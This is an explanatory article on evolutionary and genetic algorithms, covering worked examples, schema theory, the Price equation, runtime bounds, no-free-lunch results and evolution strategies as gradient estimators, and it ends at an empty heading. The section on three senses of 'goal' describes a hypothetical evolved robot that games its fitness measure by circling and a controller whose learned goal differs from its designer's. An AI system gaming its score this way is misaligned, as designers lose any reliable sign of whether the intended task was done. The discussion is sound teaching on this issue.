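# Evolutionary and genetic algorithms: how they search, how they differ from learned cognition, and what follows about goals

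## What an evolutionary algorithm is and does

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure that repeatedly varies a set of candidate solutions, scores them and keeps or copies the better ones. Engineers use them to find shapes, timetables, circuit layouts, computer programs and settings for neural networks, mostly where they can measure how good a candidate is but cannot calculate the best one directly. The idea comes from biology, where random variation and natural selection produced organisms well fitted to their surroundings without anything having to understand how an organism works. The computer version likewise changes candidates and compares their scores without a model of why one is better than another.

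Several people arrived at the idea independently in the 1950s and 1960s (Mitchell, *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, 1996). The best-known kind is the genetic algorithm, which John Holland developed at the University of Michigan. It encodes each candidate as a string of symbols and makes new strings by randomly changing one string (mutation) and usually also by joining parts of two parent strings (crossover).

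### The loop, step by step

The designer first chooses an encoding, which is a rule for writing any candidate solution as a string, called its genome. In an example from Mitchell's *Genetic Algorithms* (1995), a robot must get from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. Each move is forward, backward, left or right, so two bits encode a move and 200 bits encode a whole attempt. That makes about 1.6 × 10^60 possible genomes, far too many to try one by one. The choice of encoding matters because mutation and crossover change the genome without regard to its meaning. Holland pointed out in *Genetic Algorithms* (1992) that random edits to the text of a program in FORTRAN, an early programming language, usually leave no working program. In a useful encoding, most small changes still produce something the computer can test.

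The algorithm then creates an initial population of random genomes and scores each one using a rule called the fitness function. For the robot, the computer carries out the moves and gives a higher score the closer the robot ends up to the exit. Researchers often picture the scores as a fitness landscape, in which every possible genome is a point and its score is the height at that point. Good genomes sit on peaks. A local peak is a genome that no small change improves, though there may be a higher peak elsewhere.

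Selection is the step that determines which genomes become parents. Under fitness-proportional selection, the probability of picking genome A is f(A) / Σf(p), where f is the fitness function and the sum is over every genome p in the population. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) gives this formula and also describes tournament selection, which draws some genomes at random and compares them in pairs. According to the paper, too much randomness in selection can destroy good solutions. If selection is too strict, copies of one early high-scoring genome soon fill the population.

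Crossover and mutation turn the chosen parents into offspring. Researchers have chosen the rates of both more from experience than from principle. According to Bäck, Kononova and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Parameter Optimization*, early genetic algorithms flipped each bit with a probability of about one in a thousand, and later ones used about 1/n for a string of n bits, or one flip per string on average. Researchers crossed over between 60% and 100% of parent pairs. More recent work found that the best values depend on the problem and the population size, and often change during a run.

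In the last step of each cycle, offspring replace members of the old population. The simplest scheme replaces all of them. Holland's version discarded low-scoring strings and let parents survive, and "steady state" algorithms replace only part of the population at a time, most commonly a single member. The computer then returns to scoring. Mitchell puts a typical run at 50 to 500 or more generations. Because chance enters at almost every step, two runs on the same problem usually differ in detail, so researchers report averages over many runs.

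### One generation by hand

Mitchell works through a generation of four eight-bit strings, small enough to follow on paper. Each string's score is the number of 1s it contains. This scoring rule is called OneMax, and researchers still use it as a benchmark. *Standard Steady State Genetic Algorithms Can Hillclimb Faster than Mutation-only Evolutionary Algorithms* (2017) describes it as a test of how well a method climbs a hill. The scores below add up to 12, so each string's chance of selection is its score divided by 12. The algorithm spins a weighted roulette wheel four times to pick four parents.

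| String | Genome | Score | Chance per spin | Expected picks in four spins | Actual picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 16.7% | 0.67 | 0 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 50.0% | 2.00 | 2 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 8.3% | 0.33 | 1 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 25.0% | 1.00 | 1 |

A scored higher than C but left no offspring. This is ordinary luck, because a string with a one-in-six chance of being picked on each spin goes unpicked in all four spins 48% of the time.

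The spins pair B with D, and then B with C. In this example a pair crosses over with probability 0.7. B and D cross after the first bit, so one child takes the first bit of B and the last seven of D, and the other takes the first bit of D and the last seven of B. B and C do not cross, so their children are exact copies of them. Mutation then flips the sixth bit of one child and the first bit of another.

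| Offspring | After crossover | Score | After mutation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit of B, rest of D | 10110100 | 4 | 10110000 | 3 |
| First bit of D, rest of B | 01101110 | 5 | 01101110 | 5 |
| Copy of C | 00100000 | 1 | 00100000 | 1 |
| Copy of B | 11101110 | 6 | 01101110 | 5 |

The total rises from 12 to 14 and the average from 3 to 3.5, even though the best string of the first generation has gone. Selection picked B twice and left out A, which gave a set of parents whose scores add up to 16. Crossover can't change that total under this scoring rule, because it only moves 1s from one child to the other. The two mutations each lowered the total by one point. So all of the improvement came from selection, while crossover rearranged the bits to give later rounds new strings to select from.

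Mutation is still necessary in this example because all four original strings end in 0, so crossover among them and their descendants can never produce 11111111. Only a mutation can put a 1 in the last place. Mitchell sets the mutation rate at 0.001 per bit, which with 32 bits means about one mutation every 31 generations; she includes two in her example for illustration. At that rate, a 1 would first appear in the last place after about 250 generations on average. Holland described mutation as insurance against a population becoming so uniform that it can evolve no further. Some uniformity has already appeared in the example, where two of the four new strings are identical.

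### The main families

The oldest branch still in wide use grew out of experiments on physical objects. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, then students at the Technical University of Berlin, wanted to improve shapes such as a body in a wind tunnel by adjusting them between measurements. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) gives the two rules of their method: change all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, then keep the new setting if it is no worse and otherwise go back. In June 1964 they tried this on a jointed plate in turbulent air. It did better than adjusting one variable at a time, and better than a method that estimated the downhill direction. The result shows that the method could work, but it is weak evidence of how often it would outperform the others, because the test used a single noisy device and one of the inventors co-wrote the account.

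Evolution strategies work on real numbers and vary them by adding random noise. In a common modern form, the algorithm tries many noisy variants around a central point, then moves that point towards the variants that scored best. Most versions also adjust the size of the noise during the search. Some discard all parents after one generation, even the best, and choose the next parents from their offspring.

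Holland came to genetic algorithms because he wanted to study adaptation itself. He supplied the first mathematical account of the method, the schema theorem, which concerns how fast above-average fragments of strings spread. He held that recombining groups of genes was a critical part of evolution, and in his 1992 article he blamed the poor results of the earliest attempts on their reliance on mutation. The Berlin experiments do not fit this explanation well, since the first evolution strategy had one parent, one offspring and no crossover. A third early branch, the evolutionary programming of Lawrence Fogel and his colleagues in the United States, also relied mainly on mutation.

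*A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, by John Koza and Poli, defines genetic programming as a technique for discovering computer programs automatically by Darwinian principles. Koza, a former student of Holland's, built it into a field from the late 1980s, although others had evolved small programs before him. Genetic programming deals with the FORTRAN problem by storing each program as a tree of operations and exchanging whole branches, so the offspring still run. In some recent systems, a language model proposes the changes instead.

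Neuroevolution uses an evolutionary algorithm to set the weights or structure of a neural network. *neuroevolution book* (Miikkulainen, 2025), which announces a textbook on the subject, describes decades of work on building intelligent agents by population-based search. Bäck and colleagues describe a well-known case, the checkers player Blondie24. Its makers kept a population of 15 networks, gave each one a mutated offspring, and supplied no expert knowledge of the game. Over 165 games against people on a gaming website, the best network earned an estimated rating of about 2046, below the master threshold of 2200.

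These branches developed separately for years. *Evolutionary Computing*, by Eiben and Schoenauer, says that researchers have regarded them as "dialects" of one technology since the early 1990s. A method's name is now a better guide to its ancestry than to how it works, since many genetic algorithms use real numbers instead of bits and many evolution strategies use crossover.

### Gradient descent

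Most neural networks today learn by gradient descent, which changes all of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) at once in the direction that lowers the error fastest.

Take a model that predicts an output by multiplying its input by a parameter w. The training example has input 2 and correct output 6, and w starts at 1. The prediction is 2, and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to w:

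2 × (prediction − target) × input = 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16

The negative sign means that raising w will lower the error. The training program multiplies the slope by a small number, the learning rate, and moves w by that amount in the opposite direction. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new value is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8. The prediction becomes 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. A second step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07, and further steps bring w close to 3, where the error is zero.

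An evolution strategy can solve the same problem without the slope. It might try w = 0.7, find an error of 21.16 and reject the change, then try w = 1.3, find an error of 11.56 and keep it. With one parameter, searching without the slope wastes a few trials.

The difference becomes important when there are many parameters. Suppose the model has two inputs, 2 and −1, each with its own parameter, and both parameters start at 1. The prediction is 1, the target is again 6, and the squared error is 25. The slopes are −20 for the first parameter and +10 for the second, so training should raise the first and lower the second by half as much. Neither the directions nor the relative sizes of these changes can be worked out from the error of 25 alone. In a large network, backpropagation calculates all the slopes together by working backwards from the error through each layer.

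This is the problem of credit assignment, or working out which parts of a system caused a good or bad result. Selection uses only one score for each whole candidate. String B in the worked generation scored 6, but that score does not identify the two positions that hold a 0. An evolutionary algorithm can find them only by producing variants and comparing their total scores, and six of the eight possible single flips of B make it worse.

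Gradient descent uses extra information that is available only if the error changes smoothly with the parameters and the program has access to the calculation that produced the error. A wind tunnel provides only a measurement. An engineer can estimate slopes by changing the variables slightly and measuring again, but noise corrupts the estimates. The Berlin students' method performed better under these conditions.

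### Learned cognition

Evolution and gradient descent are both ways of producing a system. Learned cognition is a way a system may operate once it exists. Such a system has acquired internal models from experience or training, and it uses them to predict, plan and reject options without trying them. People think this way much of the time. An artificial network may do so too, whether gradient descent or selection set its weights.

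A thinker with a model can discard an option before trying it, and sometimes doesn't need to search at all. Someone who knows that the score counts 1s can just write down 11111111. For Mitchell's robot, a planner with a map can rule out every route that starts by driving into a wall, which eliminates an enormous number of genomes in a single inference. A basic genetic algorithm can identify a bad route only by scoring it with the fitness function, and a low score does not change the scores of untested routes that start the same way.

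The advantage depends on the model being right. After the plate, the Berlin group evolved a nozzle for hot water that turns partly to steam as it flows. Mutations could duplicate or delete segments, so the nozzle's length could change too. Beyer and Schwefel call the best shape "counterintuitively strange", and researchers took some time to understand the flow that made it work. Engineers relying on what they then knew would probably have rejected that shape on paper. The evolution strategy used no model of nozzles, so it didn't rule the shape out in advance.

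### Three senses of "goal"

When people say that an evolutionary algorithm "wants" a high score, or that an evolved robot "tries" to go far, they conflate three things that can differ in a single experiment.

Suppose a designer wants a robot that can cross a building, and scores each candidate controller by the distance a wheel counter records during a one-minute test. The stated objective is what the designer wants and has tried to write into the fitness function, in this case a robot that crosses buildings. The effective criterion is what the scoring and selection reward, whether or not the designer intended it. Here it is the number of wheel turns in one minute on that particular floor. A robot can satisfy this criterion by driving in tight circles or spinning its wheels on a slippery patch. Researchers use the term specification gaming for scoring well by satisfying the effective criterion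 without achieving the stated objective.

A represented goal is a goal encoded inside an agent and used by it to choose its actions. The circling robot need not have one. Its controller may just hold the left motor at full power and the right motor at half, with nothing in it that represents distance, the building or the score. Another controller might store the position of a lamp, predict where each possible turn would lead, and take the turn that ends nearest the lamp. Its represented goal is to reach the lamp. Selection could have favoured this controller because the lamp stood at the far end of a long corridor in every test. Its goal would then match neither what the designer wanted nor what the counter measured, and nobody would notice the mismatch until somebody moved the lamp.

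The effective criterion includes the fitness function, the test conditions, the length of the test and the selection rule, along with the luck that let string C reproduce while the higher-scoring A did not. Beyer and Schwefel write that every evolutionary algorithm needs a "goal oriented selection operator", and the goal they refer to is a criterion of this kind. It describes which candidates the procedure tends to keep. No part of the procedure uses it to compare courses of action, and a high score alone does not show whether the winning candidate contains a represented goal. To find out, a researcher has to examine the controller's workings or change the conditions and watch what it does.

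## Mathematical theory of how variation and selection find solutions

The four strings in the worked example improved over one generation. Theorists want to know when such improvement will continue and how long a search will take to reach the best string. The earliest general result, Holland's schema theorem of 1975, describes what happens to fragments of strings during one round of selection, crossover and mutation.

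### The schema theorem

A schema is a template that fixes the bits at some positions in a string and leaves the rest open, marked with asterisks. For example, `11******` matches every eight-bit string that starts with two 1s. The theorem puts a lower bound on how many strings in the next generation will match a schema H.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m(H,t) | number of strings in generation t that match H |
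| f(H) | average score of those strings |
| f̄ | average score of the whole population |
| l | length of each string |
| o(H) | order of H: how many positions it fixes |
| δ(H) | defining length of H: distance from its first fixed position to its last |
| p_c | probability that a pair of parents crosses over |
| p_m | probability that mutation flips any given bit |

The theorem assumes fitness-proportional selection, as in the worked example. In a population of N strings, the total score is N × f̄, and the strings that match H contribute m(H,t) × f(H) of that total. The expected number of parents that match H after N picks is therefore m(H,t) × f(H)/f̄.

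Crossover can then break the match. A single cut falls in one of the l − 1 gaps between bits, and δ(H) of those gaps lie between the first and last fixed positions. A cut anywhere else passes all the fixed bits to the same child, so the probability of a loss is at most p_c × δ(H)/(l − 1). Mutation leaves all the fixed bits alone with probability (1 − p_m)^o(H), which is at least 1 − o(H) × p_m. Multiplying the two survival probabilities and dropping a small positive term gives the theorem:

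m(H,t+1) ≥ m(H,t) · f(H)/f̄ · [1 − p_c·δ(H)/(l−1) − o(H)·p_m]

The left side is an expected number, which Malcolm Heywood makes explicit in his lecture notes by writing it as E[m(H,t+1)].

Suppose a schema's strings score 20% above average in a population of eight-bit strings, with p_c = 0.7 and p_m = 0.01. For the adjacent pair `11******`, the defining length is 1 and the guaranteed growth factor is 1.2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.02) = 1.056. For the distant pair `1******1`, the defining length is 7 and the factor is 1.2 × (1 − 0.7 − 0.02) = 0.336. The distant pair won't necessarily lose two-thirds of its copies, because the bound counts every cut between the two 1s as a loss, even though a cut does no damage when the other parent has the same bits in those places.

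In a small population, the actual number of copies can also be far from the expected number. In the worked generation, only string B matched `11******`, and it scored twice the average. With the rates used there, the theorem gives at least 1.8 expected copies in the next generation. The actual number was zero, because the cut after the first bit broke one copy and a mutation broke the other.

### The building-block hypothesis

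Crossover and mutation are least likely to disrupt short schemata that fix few positions. *An Overview of Schema Theory* calls such a schema a building block if its fitness is above average. It defines the building-block hypothesis as the claim that good genetic algorithms combine building blocks into better solutions. On this account, selection would first spread `11******` and `******11`, and crossover would then join them into `11****11`.

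The schema theorem guarantees building blocks the most growth, which seems to support the hypothesis, but it concerns only the spread of schemata that the population already contains. A search has to produce strings better than any it has. Altenberg (1995) illustrates the difference in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*. Suppose one string scores highly, all others score equally low, and the population already includes the good one. Every schema that matches the good string has above-average fitness and spreads as the theorem predicts. Yet crossing that string with others mostly produces low scorers, and a new string that matches one of these schemata is no more likely to have the high score.

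Altenberg also repeats Radcliffe's observation that the theorem holds even for a random encoding, on which a genetic algorithm should do no better than random search. Because the theorem is true whether or not the search works, it cannot explain why the search works. According to Altenberg, people had unknowingly added the assumption that belonging to a good schema correlates with having good offspring.

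Holland's other analyses do not fill the gap, according to *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm* (2007). The paper attributes the early acceptance of the building block hypothesis to its aesthetic appeal and Holland's endorsement. Stephens and Waelbroeck (1997), in *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks*, tried to improve the mathematics with an exact equation that also counts the schemata crossover creates. The equation shows fit schemata forming from smaller fit ones, which is the central idea of the hypothesis. But they found no general preference for short, low-order schemata, and large ones tend to do better where crossover rebuilds more schemata than it destroys.

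These results count against the usual view that small pieces survive because they are small, but they do not settle whether recombining pieces is useful. *An Overview of Schema Theory* points out that the plain hypothesis is so vague that some readings of it might be true, and that critics have often attacked a much stronger version. Experimenters later tested the hypothesis on "Royal Road" functions, which they designed to suit it.

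### The Price equation

George Price published a more general account of selection in 1970. Let each member of a population have a fitness w, meaning its expected number of offspring, and some measurable property z. Let Δz be the average difference in that property between a member's offspring and the member itself. The change in the population's average z over one generation is then

change in z̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

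where E is an average over the population, and the covariance Cov(w, z) is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages. The proof is bookkeeping. The offspring's average is the sum of w × (z + Δz) over all parents divided by the sum of w, and subtracting the old average leaves the two terms. The first is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of imperfect copying.

To get the schema theorem, let z be 1 for a string that matches H and 0 for any other, so that the average of z is the fraction p of the population that matches. Let w be proportional to the score f. The covariance term becomes p × (f(H) − f̄)/f̄. Adding it to p gives p × f(H)/f̄, which is the selection part of the theorem and has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating probabilities. In the copying term, strings in H lose at most the fraction p_c·δ(H)/(l−1) + o(H)·p_m, and strings outside H can only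 add matches. Leaving out these additions gives Holland's inequality. Altenberg's full derivation averages over pairs of parents, because a child produced by crossover has two parents.

If z is the score itself, the selection term is the variance of the scores divided by their mean. For the four strings of the worked example, with scores 2, 6, 1 and 3, that is 3.5/3, or about 1.17. Selection should therefore raise the average score from 3 to about 4.17 before crossover and mutation. The parents that the roulette wheel picked averaged 4.

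Altenberg answers the question that the schema theorem leaves open by choosing a different z, which is 1 for strings that score above some threshold. The equation then gives the fraction of offspring above the threshold, which he compares with the fraction that random search would produce. The algorithm beats random search only if its crossover and mutation are biased towards high scorers in general, or if fitter parents have more high-scoring offspring than less fit parents do. Its advantage therefore depends on whether the encoding and the operators suit the problem. Schemata do not appear in this condition, though they return when he applies it to crossover specifically.

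### How long a search takes

Runtime analysis studies how long a search takes, measured as the number of fitness evaluations up to the first evaluation of a best string. According to Carsten Witt, the field began in the early 1990s with very simple algorithms on very simple functions, and the standard example is still the (1+1) EA, which has one parent and one mutant. It starts with a random string of n bits and copies it, flipping each bit with probability 1/n. The copy replaces the parent if it scores at least as well.

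On OneMax, where the score counts the 1s, a short argument bounds the expected runtime. Suppose the parent has i zeros left. The probability that mutation flips one particular zero and nothing else is (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. There are i zeros to choose from, so each mutant improves on its parent with a probability of at least i/(en), and the expected wait for an improvement is at most en/i evaluations. The algorithm never accepts a lower score, so it has to leave each level at most once. Adding the waits for i = 1 up to n gives

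E[T] ≤ en × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) = e·n·H_n

as *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) states it. For n = 100, H_n is about 5.19 and the bound is about 1,410 evaluations, against 2^100 possible strings, or about 10^30. More than half of the 1,410 go on the last ten zeros, since improvements become rarer as fewer zeros remain.

The bound is slightly too high because it assumes that the search starts from all zeros and corrects only one bit at a time. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives a nearly exact formula, e·n·ln n − 1.8925n plus small terms, which comes to about 1,070 for n = 100.

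A program that prints a hundred 1s would need one evaluation. *Optimal Parameter Settings for the (1+(λ, λ)) Genetic Algorithm* (2016) excludes such programs by considering only algorithms that perform equally well for every target string, where the score is the number of bits that match the target. Even among these algorithms, the (1+1) EA is far from the fastest. Flipping each bit once in order, and keeping each flip that raises the score, finds any target in at most 101 evaluations. The (1+1) EA is slower because it keeps no record of which bits it has tested, so it keeps retesting them.

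Now suppose that one string of 100 bits scores 1 and all the others score 0. Until the search hits that string, every comparison is a tie, and selection gives no guidance. If the target is equally likely to be any string, a method that never tests the same string twice is equally likely to find it at any step, so for strings of n bits it needs (2^n + 1)/2 evaluations on average. *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation* cites this figure as the minimum for any method that learns about the problem only through evaluations. At a billion evaluations per second, 100 bits would take about 20 trillion years. OneMax has just as many strings, but comparing the scores of two strings almost always shows which is closer to the best one.

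### When crossover helps

Neither example requires crossover. To find out what crossover can add, theorists use a family of functions called Jump_k. The score rises with the number of 1s until k zeros remain. Strings with fewer zeros score much lower, except the string of all 1s, which scores highest. An algorithm therefore quickly reaches strings with k zeros and gets stuck there.

With mutation alone, all k zeros have to flip at once while the other bits stay as they are. For n = 100 and k = 4, this happens about once in 262 million attempts. Crossover can also produce the string of all ones if the population contains two strings that each have k zeros, with no zeros in the same position. Under uniform crossover, a child takes each bit from either parent with equal probability. For k = 4, the parents differ at eight positions and the child needs the 1 at each of them, so the probability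 is 1/2^8, or one in 256. In general it is one in 4^k, however long the strings are.

It is hard to get two parents that differ enough. A population stuck at this level tends to fill up with descendants of a single string, and if both parents have a 0 in the same place, crossover cannot put a 1 there. In 2002, Jansen and Wegener gave the first proof that crossover helps on Jump. Their proof covers only unusually low crossover rates, on the order of 1/(kn), as *A Tight Runtime Analysis for the cGA on Jump Functions* (2019) explains. At that rate, crossover would produce about one offspring in 400 in the example, whereas practitioners have crossed over most pairs. The low rate gives mutation time to spread the population out before crossover acts. Later researchers added mechanisms to keep the population varied, which brought the runtime down to the order of n log n + 4^k.

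According to *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026), this work led to a common belief that crossover does not help to create diversity and may even prevent it. Recent proofs have weakened the case for that belief. *Lasting Diversity and Superior Runtime Guarantees for the (μ+1) Genetic Algorithm* (2023) proves that crossover gives an advantage of at least order n on Jump functions when the population is above a size that grows only with ln n. *Achieving Tight O(4^k) Runtime Bounds on Jump_k* (2024) obtains its bound by proving that genetic algorithms can evolve nearly maximal diversity.

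Using more than two parents can help further. If three parents have their zeros in different places, a majority vote at each position gives all 1s every time. When separate populations supply such parents, this method takes on the order of n log n evaluations even for fairly large k, according to *The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2019).

Jump functions are artificial, and their best string lies exactly where recombination can reach it. *Influence of Binomial Crossover on Approximation Error of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) collects results both for and against crossover. Lehre and Yao proved that crossover can cut the runtime from exponential to polynomial on some cases of a problem from state machine testing, which is closer to engineering than Jump functions are. Other theorists constructed functions on which mutation-only algorithms are faster. When Antipov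 and Naumov moved the best string of a Jump function slightly, every algorithm they considered became slower.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, asked whether any search method is better than the others on average over all possible problems. They took a finite set of candidates and a finite set of scores, and considered every function f that assigns scores to candidates. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, they proved that

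Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sums run over all functions f, and d is the sequence of scores an algorithm has seen after m different evaluations. Averaged this way, an algorithm that climbs towards high scores finds them no faster than one that deliberately heads for low ones. When every function counts equally, the scores already seen carry no information about the rest.

Later researchers showed that the averages are equal for a set of functions if and only if all functions in the set are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, as Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Closed under permutation means that if a function belongs to the set, so does every function made by shuffling its scores among the candidates.

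Two-bit strings show why this matters. Suppose the score is the number of bits that match a hidden target, which gives four possible functions. If 00 scores 0, the target must be 11, and an algorithm that tries 11 next will beat one that tries 01. Including every other way of assigning the same four scores (0, 1, 1 and 2) to the four strings gives twelve functions. Now if 00 scores 0, each of the other three strings is equally likely to score 2, and no order of search is better than another. The set of functions on which only one string scores above zero is also closed under permutation, so no method that avoids repeats can beat blind search on that set.

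Despite the theorem, evolutionary algorithms may still do better than guessing on the problems people use them for. Igel and Toussaint argue that classes of practical problems are unlikely to be closed under permutation. For example, if similar designs usually perform similarly, shuffling their scores destroys that pattern. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) proves that local search beats blind search under a condition of this kind. Wolpert and Macready themselves concluded that performance depends on how well an algorithm matches the distribution of problems it is used on, and warned against generalising from tests on a few examples.

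The theorem also counts only evaluations of new candidates and leaves out computing time. Most evolutionary algorithms evaluate some candidates more than once. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that this alone violates the theorem's assumptions, although the repeated evaluations are wasted and give no advantage. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) found differences in efficiency between groups of algorithms on restricted sets of functions. However, it used problems of size four, which are too small to indicate how large such differences are in practice.

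### How much information selection can gather

Selection makes the genomes depend on the scoring rule, so over many generations they come to contain some information about it. Theorists measure this information in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A simple argument, which *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* traces to Kimura's work in the 1950s, sets a low limit on how much information selection can add per generation. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection has kept one in eight, which can add at most three bits.

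David MacKay argued in 1999 that recombination raises the limit. In his model, a population with genomes of G bits gains up to about one bit per generation when mutation is the only source of variation, and on the order of √G bits when recombination supplies it. A simplified calculation helps explain why. Suppose the score is the number of correct bits, three-quarters of the bits are already correct, and the better half of the offspring become the next parents. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this selection raises the average score by 0.8 standard deviations.

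Without recombination, the offspring are mutated copies of nearly identical parents. If mutation flips x bits on average, the standard deviation of the scores is about √x. But three out of four flips damage a correct bit, which lowers the average score by x/2. The net gain is 0.8√x − x/2, which is at most about 0.3 correct bits at any mutation rate. The approximation is crude for so few flips, but it does not depend on the genome length G, so a longer genome does not make the score improve faster.

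When a varied population recombines thoroughly, each bit of a child is correct or incorrect almost independently of the others. The standard deviation of the number of correct bits is then √(G × 3/4 × 1/4), and selection adds about 0.35√G correct bits per generation, or about 35 when G = 10,000. As in the worked example, recombination does not lower the average score.

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022) rejects MacKay's conclusion for living things. Its author had earlier derived a limit of typically a few bits per generation for a whole species, even with sexual reproduction. If MacKay's result applied to humans, that limit would be too low by a factor of up to about 10,000. MacKay assumes that fitness is strictly additive, with each bit contributing separately to the score, which the author considers too unrealistic for any actual organism. This objection has little force for a function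 such as OneMax, where fitness is exactly additive. For engineering problems, its force depends on how strongly the parts of a design interact.

Mutation keeps destroying information in the genome, which limits how much selection can maintain. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, imagines a prisoner who sends messages by breeding flies. She chooses which flies reproduce, and an accomplice later catches one fly and reads its genome. The most information she can send this way measures how much selection can store in a genome. In his model, this limit is proportional to 1/u² with recombination and on the order of (log N)/u without it, where u is the mutation rate per position and N is the population size.

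For u = 0.001, his formulas allow about 115,000 bits with recombination, compared with about 690 for a short genome that selection keeps free of errors. The higher figure requires a very long genome in which selection only slightly favours the right value at each position. His simulations, with 500 genomes and up to a million positions, also showed a large advantage for recombination at low mutation rates. His model is also additive, so the doubt about MacKay's assumption applies to it.

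*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* used the low limit to argue that selection could support only a small part of the human genome. A later note in it reports that a simulation with recombination did not match the claim, and that Wei Dai's rewritten version gave the same inverse-square relation that Watkins derives. Researchers still differ on what to measure. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes another definition and mentions that a naive reading puts at least 49 megabytes of reproductive information in the human genome.

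### From proofs to real problems

A runtime proof holds only for the function and algorithm it describes, and a small change in either can change the result. For example, the usual advice to flip each bit with probability 1/n depends partly on how theorists count evaluations. At that rate, more than a third of mutants are identical to their parents, and the standard analysis of OneMax counts an evaluation for each, though a sensible programmer would skip them. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* shows that if mutation always flips at least one bit, the runtime on OneMax at a rate of c/n is roughly (e^c − 1)/c × n ln n. That is about 37% lower than the standard figure at c = 1, and it keeps falling as c gets smaller.

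Counting evaluations can also make a hard problem look easy. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network. *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation* notes that a polynomial number of evaluations is nevertheless enough to solve this problem in theory, because the count leaves out the computation done between evaluations. A lower bound on evaluations is still useful because it rules out a fast search by any method that has no other source of information.

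Altenberg's condition on parents and offspring may be the most useful theoretical result for an engineer with a new problem, because it can be tested. In his example, a function of two variables has more than 500 peaks when mutation makes small random changes to the variables. If the algorithm instead stores each variable as a whole number of steps plus a remainder, with the step size matched to the function's waves, most of the peaks disappear. The function is the same, but mutation can now move from one wave to the next. Choosing that encoding requires knowing about the waves. An engineer without that knowledge can generate offspring from a sample of parents and check how often they outscore random candidates. This measurement applies to the population sampled and may change as the search continues.

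## Mathematical theory comparing evolution with gradient descent

The scores an evolutionary algorithm collects contain some information about the slopes that gradient descent calculates directly. Theorists have worked out how to extract this information, how noisy it is, and when the two methods change the same network differently.

### Estimating a slope from scores

Let θ be the parameter setting around which an evolution strategy (ES) tries its noisy variants. Each variant is θ + σε, where ε is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. If R is the scoring function, the expected score of a variant is

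J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)]

J is an average of R over the neighbourhood of θ, in which nearby points count for more than distant ones.

To find the slope of J, write the average as an integral over the points x = θ + σε. The probability density of x is a bell curve with its centre at θ, proportional to exp(−(x − θ)²/2σ²). Moving θ does not change the score at any point x. It changes only the density, and the derivative of the density with respect to θ is the density itself times (x − θ)/σ². Since x − θ = σε, that factor is ε/σ, which gives

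∇E[R(θ + σε)] = E[R(θ + σε)·ε]/σ

The left side is a slope, but the right side contains only scores and the noise that produced them. An ES estimates the slope by multiplying each variant's score by its noise, averaging the results and dividing by σ. With many parameters, θ and ε are lists of numbers, and the formula gives a slope for each parameter.

As a check, let R = −θ², θ = 1 and σ = 0.1, with two variants, ε = +1 and ε = −1.

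| ε | Variant | Score | Score × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | −1.21 | −1.21 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.81 | +0.81 |

The last column averages −0.2, and dividing by 0.1 gives −2. This matches the slope of −θ², which is −2θ, at θ = 1. The estimate is exact here because the errors of the two variants cancel. Either variant alone would give a very poor estimate, −12.1 or +8.1. Subtracting the parent's score of −1 from each score first changes these estimates to −2.1 and −1.9, and leaves the expected value the same because ε averages zero. Practical versions usually subtract the variants' average score to reduce error in the same way.

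The average of score × ε is also the covariance between score and noise, so the ES estimate has the same form as the selection term of the Price equation. If the members of a normally distributed population reproduce in proportion to their scores, selection moves the average setting by σ² times the slope of J, divided by J. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) makes a similar connection with the breeder's equation, which geneticists use to predict how a population's average traits respond to selection. The spread of the search distribution corresponds to genetic variance, so a population cannot move in a direction in which it has no variation, however steep the slope. The paper's framework does not cover discrete encodings such as bit strings.

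### Climbing the average of a neighbourhood

The formula gives the slope of J, which can differ from the slope of R. For R = −θ², the two slopes are the same everywhere, because J is −θ² − σ². They differ on a landscape with two bell-shaped hills far apart, one 2 high with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other 1 high with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging with σ = 0.1 reduces the narrow hill from 2 to about 0.20 and the broad one from 1 to about 0.98, so J is highest on the broad hill even though R is highest on the narrow one. An ES therefore climbs towards settings whose neighbours also score well, and can pass over a better setting whose neighbours score badly.

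Averaging also produces a slope where R has none. Suppose a candidate scores 1 if θ is above zero and 0 otherwise. R is flat on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent on R has no direction to follow. At θ = −0.1 with σ = 0.1, about 16% of variants land above zero, and J has a slope of about 2.4. An ES can therefore use scores that change in jumps, such as the number of questions a system answers correctly.

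The value of σ is part of the effective criterion because it determines which neighbours affect the search. Two runs with the same fitness function but different values of σ therefore optimize different objectives.

### Mutation and selection as noisy gradient descent

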